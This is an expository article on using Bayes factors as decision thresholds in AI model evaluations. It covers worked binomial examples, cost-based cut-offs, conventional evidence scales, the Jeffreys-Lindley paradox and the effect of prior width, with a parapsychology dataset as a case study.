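# Bayes factors as decision thresholds in AI evaluation: how sample size and prior choice change the verdict

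## What a Bayes factor is and how an evaluation turns it into a decision

A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by the probability of the same data under another. A factor of 9 means the data were nine times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. Researchers in astrophysics, forensics, psychology and economics use Bayes factors to test hypotheses. A Bayes factor can provide evidence for or against a hypothesis, whereas an ordinary significance test can only reject it or fail to reject it.

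A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. An evaluator can't observe the underlying rate directly, so they have to run the test repeatedly, count the results, and then decide whether to certify the model, hold it back or keep testing. A Bayes factor threshold is a rule for making that decision. The evaluator picks a number, often 3 or 10, and acts once the Bayes factor passes it. The rule can be hard to judge because the factor depends on the share of runs that went wrong, the number of runs, and the range of rates that the evaluator lets the second hypothesis cover.

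Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the idea behind the Bayes factor to three articles by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, published between 1919 and 1923, which gave a general law a prior probability of its own. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked through a case that put some of the probability on one exact value and spread the rest over a range. Jeffreys built his significance tests on that structure from 1935 onwards. The statistician I. J. Good later named it the Bayes factor and credited it to Alan Turing, who had called it the "factor".

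### A test of ten trials

Suppose a developer's last model completed a dangerous task, such as writing a working exploit for a known software flaw, in 2% of attempts. An evaluator gives the new model ten attempts. Each attempt is a trial, meaning one run of the model on one test item. A trial is scored 1 if the model completes the task and 0 if it does not. A score of 1 is called a success, even though the outcome is undesirable.

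The unknown rate θ is the probability of success on any one trial. The null hypothesis, H0, is that the new model has the same success rate as the old one, θ = 0.02. The alternative hypothesis, H1, is that the rate is something else. H1 alone doesn't specify the probability of the data, so the evaluator has to add a prior, a probability distribution over θ that she fixes before seeing the data. The simplest choice is uniform from 0 to 1, which makes a rate near 3% as likely as one near 30% or 90%.

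Suppose the model succeeds once in the ten trials. The likelihood is the probability of the data at a given rate, and for k successes in n independent trials, in the order in which they came, it is θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k). Under H0 that is 0.02 × 0.98^9, or about 0.0167. H1 has no single rate to put into the formula, so the evaluator averages the likelihood over the whole prior. The result is the marginal likelihood. For a uniform prior the average works out to B(k+1, n−k+1), where B is the beta function, equal here to k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!. One success in ten gives 1/110, or about 0.0091. (H0 names one rate, so its marginal likelihood is just its likelihood.) The Bayes factor for H0 over H1 is the ratio of the two, 0.0167/0.0091, or about 1.8. In general, as Kazin (2026), in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, writes it for binary data:

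BF01 = θ0^k (1−θ0)^(n−k) / B(k+1, n−k+1)

Here θ0 is the success rate under H0. BF01 measures support for H0 over H1, and its inverse, BF10, measures support for H1 over H0. Counting the different orders in which the successes could have occurred would multiply the numerator and denominator by the same number, so it doesn't change the Bayes factor. Including that number does make the arithmetic easy to check, because every count from 0 to 10 then has probability 1/11 under a uniform prior.

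| Successes in 10 trials | Probability under H0 | Probability under H1 | BF01 | BF10 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.817 | 0.091 | 9.0 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.091 | 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.0153 | 0.091 | 0.17 | 5.9 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 109 | 0.0009 |

In the second row, the factor leans slightly towards H0 even though one success in ten is an observed rate of 10%, five times the baseline. This happens because the calculation for H1 averages over all the rates in the prior. Half of the uniform prior is on rates above 50%, where one success in ten trials would be very rare, and those rates lower the average. How much they lower it depends on the width of the prior and the number of trials.

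Under H1, the data also change which rates are plausible. The posterior is the probability distribution over the rate given the data, and with a uniform prior it is Beta(k+1, n−k+1). One success in ten trials gives a posterior mean of 17%. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. If the evaluator cuts 2.5% of the probability off each end, the interval runs from 2.3% to 41%. If she takes the shortest possible interval, it runs from about 0.6% to 37%. The old baseline of 2% falls outside the first interval but inside the second, which suggests how little ten trials can settle.

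The last column of the table comes from the older tradition of significance testing. A p-value is the probability, if H0 is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed (here, at least as many successes). A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. A testing rule's false-positive rate is how often it rejects H0 when H0 is true, and its false-negative rate is how often it accepts H0 when H0 is false.

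Any Bayes factor threshold has error rates of this kind, whether or not the evaluator calculates them. Suppose she certifies the model when BF01 passes 3, flags it when BF10 passes 3, and otherwise reports no verdict. With ten trials, she will certify on zero successes, stay undecided on one, and flag on two or more. If the true rate is 2%, she wrongly flags the model 1.6% of the time, and if it is 10%, she wrongly certifies it 35% of the time. The chance of wrong certification averaged over the whole uniform prior is only 9%, because that average includes many dangerous models whose success rates are so high that ten trials would almost always catch them.

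### From the factor to the odds

A Bayes factor is not the probability that a hypothesis is true. To get that, the evaluator needs her prior odds, the ratio of the probabilities she gave H0 and H1 before the test. Bayes' theorem then gives

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

Ten failures in ten attempts give BF01 = 9.0. An evaluator who began at even odds should now give H0 a probability of 90%. A colleague who thought the model had only a 10% chance of matching the old baseline began at odds of 1 to 9, so the same result brings her to 50%. They agree about the evidence and differ only in their prior odds. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) applies this to science in general, where an experiment has to produce a larger ratio to be equally convincing when the prior odds of an effect are low.

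Haldane's 1932 example applies the product to a larger sample. He wanted to know whether two genes of a primrose lay on the same chromosome. Genes on different chromosomes would separate in exactly half of the offspring. Because the primrose has twelve pairs of chromosomes of similar size, he set the prior probability that the genes lay on different chromosomes at 11/12. He gave the remaining 1/12 to the same chromosome, with the separation rate spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Then he imagined 400 seedlings, of which 160 showed the separation. As Etz and Wagenmakers recount, the probability that the genes lay on different chromosomes fell to 0.028. His figures imply a Bayes factor of about 386 in favor of the same chromosome, enough to outweigh the prior odds of 11 to 1 against it.

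### A threshold from costs

Posterior odds still leave open what to do. For that the evaluator has to say how bad each mistake would be. Let a false alarm (flagging a model when H0 is true) cost C_FP, let a miss (certifying a model when H1 is true) cost C_FN, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Write p for the posterior probability of H1. Certifying then has an expected loss of C_FN × p, and flagging has an expected loss of C_FP × (1−p). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

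C_FP × (1−p) < C_FN × p, or p/(1−p) > C_FP/C_FN.

The left side of the second inequality is the posterior odds of H1, which equal BF10 times the prior odds of H1. Dividing by the prior odds gives the rule: flag the model when

BF10 > (C_FP/C_FN) × P(H0)/P(H1),

and certify it when BF01 exceeds the inverse, (C_FN/C_FP) × P(H1)/P(H0). Ma (2026), in *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection*, states the same inequality for a different problem, deciding whether a text carries the hidden statistical mark that some developers put into their models' output.

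At even prior odds, then, ten trials with no successes justify certification only if a miss is less than nine times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems low for a dangerous capability. If a miss is fifty times as bad, the evaluator needs BF01 above 50, which no number of trials without a success can produce in this set-up. The factor peaks at 18.6 after 48 or 49 trials and then falls, because a long enough run of failures becomes improbable even at a success rate of 2%. Strong prior evidence for H0 lowers the factor she needs. With prior odds of 9 to 1 for H0, perhaps because the new model is a minor update of the old one, the same ratio of fifty requires a factor of only 5.6, and ten trials with no successes are enough.

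This derivation assumes that the evaluator must decide now. If she can run more trials, she has a third option, which is to wait. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), which covers experiments that compare two versions of a product, adds a fixed cost for every observation and works out the best policy step by step. At each step, the experimenter compares the expected loss of accepting H0, the expected loss of rejecting it, and the cost of one more observation plus the expected loss after it. When the posterior probability of H1 is close to 0 or 1, another observation is unlikely to change the decision and so is not worth its cost. At probabilities in between, it may be. The policy therefore sets two thresholds on the Bayes factor, and the experimenter keeps testing while the Bayes factor is between them. Both thresholds depend on the costs and the prior odds.

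### The conventional cut-offs

The thresholds people use in practice come from verbal scales for the strength of evidence. Jeffreys labeled ranges of the Bayes factor in steps of half a power of ten. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) dropped one of his grades and raised the threshold for "strong" evidence. Lee and Wagenmakers later kept roughly the same ranges as Jeffreys but softened some of his labels. StatLect's *Jeffreys scale* shows the two later versions side by side.

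| Scale | Grades of evidence |
|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 1–3.2 barely worth mentioning; 3.2–10 substantial; 10–32 strong; 32–100 very strong; above 100 decisive |
| Lee and Wagenmakers | 1–3 anecdotal; 3–10 moderate; 10–30 strong; 30–100 very strong; above 100 extreme |
| Kass and Raftery | 1–3 barely worth mentioning; 3–20 positive; 20–150 strong; above 150 very strong |

A factor of 15 is "strong" on the first two scales but only "positive" on the third. This difference matters because the boundaries between the labels have become decision rules. For example, the stopping rule that Kazin takes from the psychologist John Kruschke is to collect data until BF01 reaches 3 or falls to 1/3, and then accept or reject H0.

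None of these scales accounts for how bad each kind of error is. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) notes that when Jeffreys worked out the cut-off that makes the fewest errors, treating both kinds as equally bad and giving the hypotheses equal prior weight, he got a factor of 1. That is the loss-based rule above with both ratios set to one. Any other cut-off implies that at least one of the ratios is different. An evaluator who certifies at BF01 > 3 from even prior odds is acting as if a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm, and at 20 as if it were twenty times as bad. If she thought beforehand that H1 was four times as probable as H0, a cut-off of 10 would imply that a miss is only 2.5 times as bad. She may find these ratios acceptable, but she can't justify them from the scale alone.

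The threshold of 20 can also be derived as 1/0.05. Under suitable conditions, rejecting H0 only when BF10 is at least 20 keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%. Ma rightly separates this threshold from the one based on losses, because it limits how often false positives occur without considering the losses from either false positives or false negatives.

### What evaluators report now

Much of this is some distance from current practice. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, writing from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that most evaluations still report a single average score with no systematic account of its uncertainty. (His own proposal is to stop testing once a credible interval is narrow enough.)

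Evaluators who report uncertainty mostly use error bars based on the central limit theorem, which treats the average of many results as normally distributed. That works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but many newer ones have far fewer because expert-written problems and long agent tasks are expensive. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this approximation on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution, simulated 200 sets of results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. Even at 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The worst case is a record with no successes or no failures, where the formula gives an interval of zero width. For ten trials without a failure, it would put the failure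 rate at exactly 0%. The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, which uses a uniform prior, runs from 0.2% to 28%. They also recommend the non-Bayesian Wilson interval, which has nearly the same upper end.

Several groups have built evaluation methods around posteriors of this sort. UK AISI's *HiBayES* fits multilevel models, with repeated runs grouped by question and questions grouped by subject area, and reports posterior averages with 95% intervals. It compares rival statistical models of the results using information criteria, which weigh a model's fit against its complexity, though a Bayes factor could also be used for this. In *Don't Pass@k* (2025), Hariri, Samandar and colleagues want to replace pass@k, a popular measure of whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, with a posterior estimate of the success rate. They declare a difference between two models only when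 the credible intervals do not overlap, and add samples until the intervals reach a width set in advance. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), Kher, Wu and colleagues give each prompt its own posterior, so they can estimate, for instance, how many prompts in a test the model handles properly at least 95% of the time, which cannot be worked out from an average over the whole test.

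Other methods report the probability of a claim. Two posteriors can be used to calculate the probability that one model's success rate is higher than another's, which Bowyer and colleagues count among the main benefits of the approach. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, rank a new model against six reference models and give a probability for each place the model could take. With 50 questions they could place DeepSeek-R1 between two OpenAI models, o3-mini-high and o1, but with ten or fewer, no place had a probability above one half. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, applies the idea to regression testing, the routine check that an update has not made a system worse. He calculates the posterior probability that the new version's pass rate has dropped by more than a margin the tester chooses. With his usual settings, the update fails if that probability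 exceeds 95%, passes if it is below 10%, and is otherwise judged "inconclusive".

These rules all turn a posterior into a verdict without a Bayes factor, and Bayes factor thresholds are rare. No published evaluation of a frontier model appears to use one like that in the ten-trial example, which tests an exact null against a spread-out alternative, although developers' own safety documents may contain exceptions. Two methods come close. Bhardwaj also offers a sequential test that compares two exact pass rates, such as 90% and 80%, by the ratio of their likelihoods, which is a Bayes factor because both hypotheses are single values. With error rates of 5% and 10%, the test fails the system once the ratio reaches 18 in favour of the lower rate and passes it once the ratio reaches 9.5 in favour of the higher. Neither hypothesis needs a prior over rates, so the test doesn't do the averaging that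 produced the odd second row of the table. Ma's watermark detector does average over a range of alternatives. Ma derives the loss-based threshold for it, but in the main comparisons with other detectors he sets the cut-offs by simulation to give each detector a false-positive rate of 5%.

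## How the number of trials and the width of the prior move the Bayes factor

With n trials, a uniform prior under H1 gives each of the n + 1 possible counts of successes the same probability, 1/(n+1). Under H0, which fixes a single rate θ0, the probable counts lie in a band around nθ0. The band's width grows only like √n, and each count inside it has a probability of very roughly 1/√n. A result inside the band is therefore roughly √n times as probable under H0 as under H1, so the Bayes factor favors H0 more strongly as n grows. The size of the Bayes factor also depends on how far the result lies from nθ0 and how wide a range of rates H1 covers.

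### The formula for normal data

The algebra is simplest for scores on a continuous scale, such as a grader's mark for each answer. Suppose the marks vary around an unknown mean θ with a known standard deviation σ. H0 sets θ to a stated value θ0. Under H1 the prior for θ is a normal curve centred on θ0 with standard deviation τ, so τ measures the width of the prior. Lopes and Polson (2018), in *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*, derive the Bayes factor quickly by working out the test statistic's distribution under each hypothesis and comparing the two.

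The average x̄ of n marks varies around θ with a standard error (the standard deviation of an average over repeated samples) of σ/√n. The test statistic z is the distance from the average to θ0 in standard errors:

z = √n (x̄ − θ0) / σ

If H0 is true, z follows a normal curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If H1 is true, z varies for two reasons. The marks are as noisy as before, which contributes a variance of 1, and θ itself may lie some way from θ0. The prior variance of θ is τ², and dividing it by the squared standard error, σ²/n, puts it on the scale of z, where it becomes nτ²/σ². Independent variances add, so under H1 z follows a normal curve with mean 0 and variance

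A = 1 + nτ²/σ²

The Bayes factor is the height of the H0 curve at the observed z divided by the height of the H1 curve at the same point. The constant 1/√(2π) appears in both and cancels, which leaves

BF01 = exp(−z²/2) / [exp(−z²/(2A)) / √A] = √A · exp(−(z²/2)(1 − 1/A))

Since 1 − 1/A equals nτ²/(σ² + nτ²), the full expression is

BF01 = √(1 + nτ²/σ²) · exp(−(z²/2) · nτ²/(σ² + nτ²))

The exponential measures how badly H0 fits the data. For a given z it can't fall below exp(−z²/2). The square root has no ceiling, and it always favours H0. Once nτ²/σ² is large, the expression is close to

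BF01 ≈ (τ√n/σ) · exp(−z²/2)

where τ√n/σ is simply the width of the prior divided by the standard error. Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, gives the usual name for the inverse of that ratio, the Ockham factor. It penalises H1 for being vague about θ, much as Ockham's razor counts against a needlessly flexible theory.

The number of trials and the width of the prior enter the formula only through the product nτ²/σ², so at a given z, quadrupling the trials has the same effect as doubling τ. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, points out that the equation can therefore be read in two different ways, as a result about large samples or as one about vague priors. Writers have used the same name for both, which has caused a good deal of confusion in the literature.

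### The same result for successes and failures

Harold Jeffreys had an argument that carries over directly to success rates. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, reproduce it from his work of 1936 and 1937. Suppose that under H1 the unknown quantity might lie anywhere in a range of length m, with no part of the range more likely than another. The estimate from a large sample then has a probability density of about 1/m wherever it falls. Under H0 the estimate follows a normal curve around the null value, with standard error s. The ratio of the two densities is

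BF01 ≈ m/(√(2π) s) · exp(−z²/2)

For a success rate with a uniform prior from 0 to 1, m is 1. The standard error under H0 is √(θ0(1−θ0)/n). Substituting both gives

BF01 ≈ √(n / (2πθ0(1−θ0))) · exp(−z²/2)

For a null of 50%, the square root simplifies to √(2n/π). With 60 successes in 100 trials, z = 2, and the approximation gives 7.98 × 0.135 = 1.08. The exact formula used in the ten-trial example gives 1.10.

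The approximation is much less reliable when the null rate is near 0, because the binomial distribution is lopsided there and a normal curve fits its tail badly. With a null rate of 2% and 30 successes in 1,000 trials, the approximation gives a Bayes factor of 7.0, while the exact value is 8.1. With 120 successes in 4,000 trials, it gives 0.007, a third of the exact value of 0.021. The exact formula is therefore the better choice for low null rates, and any statistics package can evaluate it.

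### A fixed p-value and a growing sample

Suppose z stays at 1.96 while the number of trials grows. The two-sided p-value is then 0.05 at every sample size. The exponential stays at exp(−1.96²/2) = 0.1465, and only the square root changes. The results for a null of 50% and a uniform alternative are as follows.

| Trials | Observed rate | √(2n/π) | BF01 | Probability of H0, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
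| 100 | 59.8% | 7.98 | 1.2 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 53.1% | 25.2 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 51.0% | 79.8 | 12 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 50.3% | 252 | 37 | 97% |

Exact calculations for coin tosses, published by Edwards, Lindman and Savage in 1963 and reprinted by Lopes and Polson, show the same pattern. For each number of tosses, they use the smallest number of heads at which a 5% test would reject a fair coin. The Bayes factor in favor of a fair coin is 0.8 at 32 heads in 50 tosses, 1.1 at 60 in 100, 2.2 at 220 in 400, and 11.7 at 5,098 in 10,000.

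With 1,000 trials, an evaluator who certifies at BF01 > 3 would thus certify on a result for which a significance test rejects the null hypothesis. This conflict, known as the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, grows with the number of trials, and at 10,000 a result with the same p-value would meet a cut-off of 10.

The column of observed rates helps explain the result. To keep z at 1.96 in a larger sample, the observed rate has to move closer to 50%. At 100,000 trials it is 50.3%, which is a poor match for exactly 50% but a far worse match for nearly every other rate in the uniform prior. Edwards, Lindman and Savage made the same point with tail areas. When H0 is true, z lands between 1.96 and 2.58 about 2% of the time. If every value of z from −20 to 20 is equally likely under H1, z lands in that interval only 0.62/40, or 1.55%, of the time, so a result there is slightly less likely under H1 than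 under H0.

In a 1934 letter to the statistician Ronald Fisher, Jeffreys complained about the custom of keeping a term in an equation whenever it exceeded "some arbitrary multiple of its standard error". His own tests used a multiple that rises with the sample size. In the approximation for a 50% null, the evidence is balanced (BF01 = 1) when z = √(ln(2n/π)). Jeffreys derived the same expression for a coefficient in a least-squares fit and tabulated it in 1936. The balance point is 1.36 standard errors at 10 observations, 2.04 at 100, 2.54 at 1,000 and 3.33 at 100,000. Because it rises very slowly, he thought his tests and Fisher's would seldom disagree in practice.

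Jeffreys did find one case where the p-value and the Bayes factor disagreed. Astronomers had measured an excess motion in the orbit of Venus that, if real, contradicted Einstein's law of gravitation. It was 3.5 standard errors from zero, for a p-value of about 0.0004, but it rested on 12,319 observations. With the range of motions that Jeffreys allowed under H1, the Bayes factor was about 6 in favour of no excess. In 1937 he asked Fisher whether any statistician had ever dismissed so large a deviation as chance. Fisher was inclined to accept the astronomers' judgement that this one was chance, but maintained that the p-value was small enough to claim significance. Jeffreys replied that the two of them would rarely disagree.

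The British statistician Dennis Lindley made the result well known, and called it a "paradox", in a short article of 1957. He showed that a result can be significant at the 5% level while the posterior probability of H0 is 95%. Robert calculates that this takes 16,818 observations if τ equals σ, z is 1.96 and the prior odds are even. The formula gives the same answer, since √16,819 is 129.7, and 129.7 × 0.1465 is 19.0, or odds of 19 to 1. If H0 starts out ten times as probable as H1, 164 observations are enough. Lindley credited Jeffreys with the discovery but thought he had played down the discrepancy. Wagenmakers and Ly dispute this, and their quotations from 16 articles and two books largely support them on the theory, though Jeffreys plainly did play down the practical consequences.

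*Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) notes that the limit holds for any positive prior probability of H0, however small. Wagenmakers and Ly show that the effect appears whenever the prior under H0 is more concentrated around the null value than the prior under H1, even if H0 is not an exact value. But giving H0 some width limits the effect. If H0 spreads θ around θ0 with a small standard deviation ε, the variance of z under H0 is 1 + nε²/σ². With z fixed, BF01 then levels off near τ/ε once the standard error is well below ε.

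Jeffreys's earliest example suits model evaluation rather well because it compares two measured rates instead of one measured rate and a known baseline. Each sample gets a uniform prior, and under H0 the two underlying rates are equal. If each sample has 500 successes in 1,000 trials, BF01 is 17.8. Testing one such sample against a known rate of 50% would give 25.2, so having to estimate the baseline weakens the support for H0. If the first model succeeds in 50% of its trials, the second has to reach 55.4% before BF01 falls to 1, by which point the p-value for the difference is 0.016.

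### Fixed data and a wider prior

Within months of Lindley's article, M. S. Bartlett noticed that Lindley had taken the prior under H1 to be constant over some interval but had left the interval's length out of his formula. Cousins explains that this length belongs in the numerator of BF01, so doubling it doubles the support for H0 with the same data.

With 100 marks and z = 3 (p = 0.0027), BF01 is √101 × exp(−4.455), or 0.12, if τ equals σ. That is more than 8 to 1 against H0. The same data give a BF01 of 1.1 if τ is ten times σ, 11 if it is a hundred times σ, and 111 if it is a thousand times σ. For any data, a wide enough prior makes the Bayes factor favor H0 over H1.

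BF01 grows in proportion to τ only when the prior is wide relative to the standard error. At zero width, H1 is the same as H0 and BF01 is 1. If z is greater than 1, widening the prior at first lowers BF01, because H1 comes to include values that fit the data better than θ0 does. Differentiating the formula shows that the minimum is at A = z², where BF01 is z · exp(−(z²−1)/2). For z = 3 the minimum is 0.055, or 18 to 1 against H0, at a width of 0.28σ. For z = 1.96 it is 0.47, so with a normal prior centred on the null value, a result that is only just significant at the 5% level gives odds of at most about 2 to 1 against H0. If z is below 1, BF01 is above 1 at every width above zero.

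This behaviour surprises people who have used Bayesian methods only for estimation, where the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 1,000 trials. A uniform prior from 0 to 100% and a uniform prior from 0 to 50% give practically the same posterior for the success rate, because the data and the posterior are both far below 50%. But the Bayes factor in favour of a 2% baseline is 8.1 with the wider prior and 4.0 with the narrower one, and more data would not remove this twofold difference.

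As the prior widens without limit, BF01 goes to infinity for any data. Some analysts use a flat "improper" prior over the whole number line, which has no finite total probability. Ormerod, Stewart and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors*, note that such a prior brings an arbitrary constant into the Bayes factor, which the analyst could choose to produce any verdict they like. Robert thinks it is coherent for BF01 to go to infinity as the prior widens, because someone who has no idea what the alternative is has no grounds for choosing it. Ormerod and colleagues consider this a more serious practical problem than the arbitrary constant, because diffuse priors can leave a test with very little power to detect a real effect.

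Bartlett's effect is somewhat limited for success rates, because they can't go below 0 or above 1. A uniform prior on the rate has a density of 1 everywhere and can't become any flatter. But some evaluators put a normal prior on the log-odds, ln(θ/(1−θ)), whose width has no limit. A very wide prior on the log-odds puts most of its probability near rates of 0 and 1 and almost none in between, so Bartlett's effect occurs in full. Even the uniform prior is far wider than the range of rates an evaluator might seriously expect when the baseline is 2%.

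### A real difference of fixed size

In an actual evaluation, z does not stay fixed as n grows. Holding it fixed is a mathematical device, as Robert and Ormerod et al. both stress. If H0 is true, z keeps varying like a standard normal variable however large the sample becomes. If H0 is false, z grows in proportion to √n, and the z² in the exponential eventually outweighs the square root in front of it. The Bayes factor is therefore consistent, meaning that with enough data it favours whichever hypothesis is true, but an evaluator still needs to know how much data is enough.

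Suppose the baseline success rate is 2% (H0) and the new model succeeds in 3% of its trials. The exact Bayes factor for H0 against a uniform alternative is (n+1) times the binomial probability of the observed count under H0. For 3 successes in 100 trials, that probability is 161,700 × 0.02³ × 0.98⁹⁷ = 0.182, and multiplying by 101 gives 18.4. The table repeats the calculation for larger samples, and its last column gives the factor if the observed rate is exactly 2% instead. The p-values are one-sided and include only results at least as high as the observed one.

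| Trials | Successes at 3% | p-value | BF01, observed rate 3% | BF01, observed rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.32 | 18 | 28 |
| 200 | 6 | 0.21 | 21 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.021 | 8.1 | 90 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 0.0017 | 1.2 | 127 |
| 4,000 | 120 | 0.000015 | 0.021 | 180 |

At an observed rate of 3%, BF01, which measures support for H0, rises until a little past 200 trials and then falls. It stays above 1 until about 2,100 trials and reaches 10 to 1 against H0 at about 3,250. An evaluator who certifies the model when BF01 exceeds 10 would have certified it at 100 trials, even though the observed rate was 1.5 times the baseline.

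A slightly different approximation shows where the rise and fall come from. Write r for the observed rate. For large n,

BF01 ≈ √(n / (2πr(1−r))) · exp(−nD)

where D = r ln(r/θ0) + (1−r) ln((1−r)/(1−θ0)). D is the average evidence against θ0 in each trial, on a logarithmic scale. Here it is 0.03 × ln(1.5) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.98) = 0.01216 − 0.00995, or about 0.0022. At 1,000 trials the square root is 74.0 and the exponential is 0.109, and their product is 8.1, in agreement with the exact result. At 4,000 trials the square root has only doubled, to 148, while the exponential has fallen to 0.00014. The peak comes where n = 1/(2D), at about 226 trials. A smaller difference has a smaller D, and so a later and higher peak.

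When a record has no successes, the Bayes factor rises and falls in the same way, but its front term grows like n rather than √n because the likelihood peaks at a success rate of zero, the edge of the range.

Real counts would scatter around these idealised ones. A model with a true rate of 3% will typically succeed between 25 and 35 times in 1,000 trials. BF01 falls from 45 at 25 successes to 0.6 at 35. If evaluators certified models with BF01 > 3 after 1,000 trials, they would certify this model 69% of the time.

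The width of the prior matters just as much here as it did for normal data. Suppose the evaluator had thought beforehand that an update might raise the rate to 4% at most, and had used a uniform prior from 2% to 4%. That prior is fifty times as dense as the uniform prior from 0 to 1 because it covers a fiftieth of the range. With 30 successes in 1,000 trials, about 93% of the area under the likelihood lies between 2% and 4%. The marginal likelihood under H1 is therefore 50 × 0.93, or about 46.5, times what it was under the wider prior. BF01 falls from 8.06 to 8.06/46.5 = 0.17, which changes the odds from 8 to 1 in favour of the baseline rate to nearly 6 to 1 against it.

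A narrow prior makes it harder to get strong evidence for H0 when H0 is true. If the model succeeds in exactly 20 of 1,000 trials, the uniform prior from 0 to 1 gives BF01 = 90, while the prior from 2% to 4% gives only 3.2. The data fit the 2% baseline as closely as possible, but 1,000 trials are too few to clearly distinguish 2% from 2.3% or 2.5%, and the narrow prior puts much of its probability on rates like those.

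### How slowly support for a true null builds

The values in the last column of the table grow only about as fast as √n, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 trials doubles the support for a true null, from 90 to 180. If the observed rate is 3%, the same increase in trials divides the factor by almost 400. Evidence against a false null eventually grows exponentially with the number of trials, while evidence for a true null always grows more slowly, at least when the prior, like these, gives some weight to rates right next to the null value. The predictions under such rates are almost identical to those under H0, so only a very large sample can rule them out.

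Jeffreys illustrated the asymmetry with a coin. It takes 160 tosses that split exactly 80 to 80 to reach odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a fair coin, but only seven tosses that all come up heads to reach 10 to 1 against it. Each further factor of ten in favour of the fair coin requires a hundred times as many tosses, so odds of 100 to 1 need nearly 16,000 and odds of 1,000 to 1 need about 1.6 million. Jeffreys thought this was right, because the harder people have looked for an effect without finding one, the more confident they should gradually become that it isn't there.

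A fixed threshold on the Bayes factor behaves like a significance test that grows stricter as the sample grows. Dobyns (1992), in *On the Bayesian Analysis of REG Data*, compared two analysts who test whether a machine produces successes at a rate of exactly 50%, when the true rate is either 50% or 50.02%. The classical analyst rejects H0 at p ≤ 0.01. The Bayesian uses a uniform prior under the alternative and accepts whichever hypothesis the Bayes factor favours. With 100 million trials, the classical analyst misses the biased machine 8% of the time and the Bayesian misses it 60% of the time. At 150 million trials the figures are 1% and 27%, and at a billion both are negligible. The Bayesian's false-alarm rate falls from 0.3% at 10,000 trials to about 0.002% at 100 million, while the classical analyst's stays at 1%.

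### A sample of a hundred million

Dobyns chose those sample sizes because he had a real data set of about that size, which is now a standard example in the literature on the paradox. Ormerod and colleagues report it as 52,263,470 successes in 104,490,000 trials, a rate of 50.018%. The p-value against a null of exactly 50% is about 0.0003 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 50.008% to 50.027%, yet the Bayes factor favours 50%.

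The data come from a parapsychology experiment at Princeton University, reported by Jahn, Dunne and Nelson (1987) in *Engineering Anomalies Research*, in which people tried to influence an electronic noise source by intention alone. The device sampled random pulses in batches of 200 and counted how many matched a regular alternating pattern. The operator tried to push the count up or down, in a direction stated in advance, and a pulse counts as a success if it went the intended way. The results table lists 522,450 batches across the two directions, which gives the 104,490,000 trials. Dobyns puts the excess over an even split at 18,471, which makes 52,263,471 successes, one more than Ormerod and colleagues print. The standard deviation of the count is half the square root of 104,490,000, or 5,111, so z = 18,471/5,111 = 3.61.

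Jahn and colleagues pooled data collected over about seven years from 33 anonymous volunteers, none of whom claimed any special ability, although Sprenger (2013), in *Testing a Precise Null Hypothesis*, and later Ormerod and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of one subject's claimed powers. One volunteer supplied 21% of the batches and, by the laboratory's own figures, more than half of the excess. Without that volunteer's data, z would be about 1.8. Both the p-value and the Bayes factor treat all the pulses as independent draws at a single rate, an assumption that looks doubtful when one volunteer contributed so much of the excess.

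With a uniform alternative, the approximation gives a BF01 of √(2 × 104,490,000/π) × exp(−6.53) = 8,156 × 0.00146, or about 11.9. Sprenger quotes the same figure, 12 to 1 for H0, from a 1990 analysis by William Jefferys (not Harold Jeffreys). Ormerod and colleagues instead use the Jeffreys prior for a success rate, a U-shaped curve with density 1/(π√(θ(1−θ))), and their result corresponds to a BF01 of about 18.7. The data are so precise that only the prior's density near 50% matters. That density is 1 for the uniform prior and 2/π, or about 0.64, for the Jeffreys prior, which puts more of its probability near 0 and 1. Dividing 11.9 by 2/π gives about 18.7, so the difference in density explains the whole gap between the two Bayes factors.

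The Jeffreys prior sometimes favours H0 less than the uniform prior does. At a rate of 3%, its density is about 1.9, nearly twice that of the uniform prior. With 30 successes in 1,000 trials and a 2% baseline, it gives a BF01 of 4.3, while the uniform prior gives 8.1. Analysts use both priors as neutral defaults, but only the uniform prior's result would pass a cut-off of 5.

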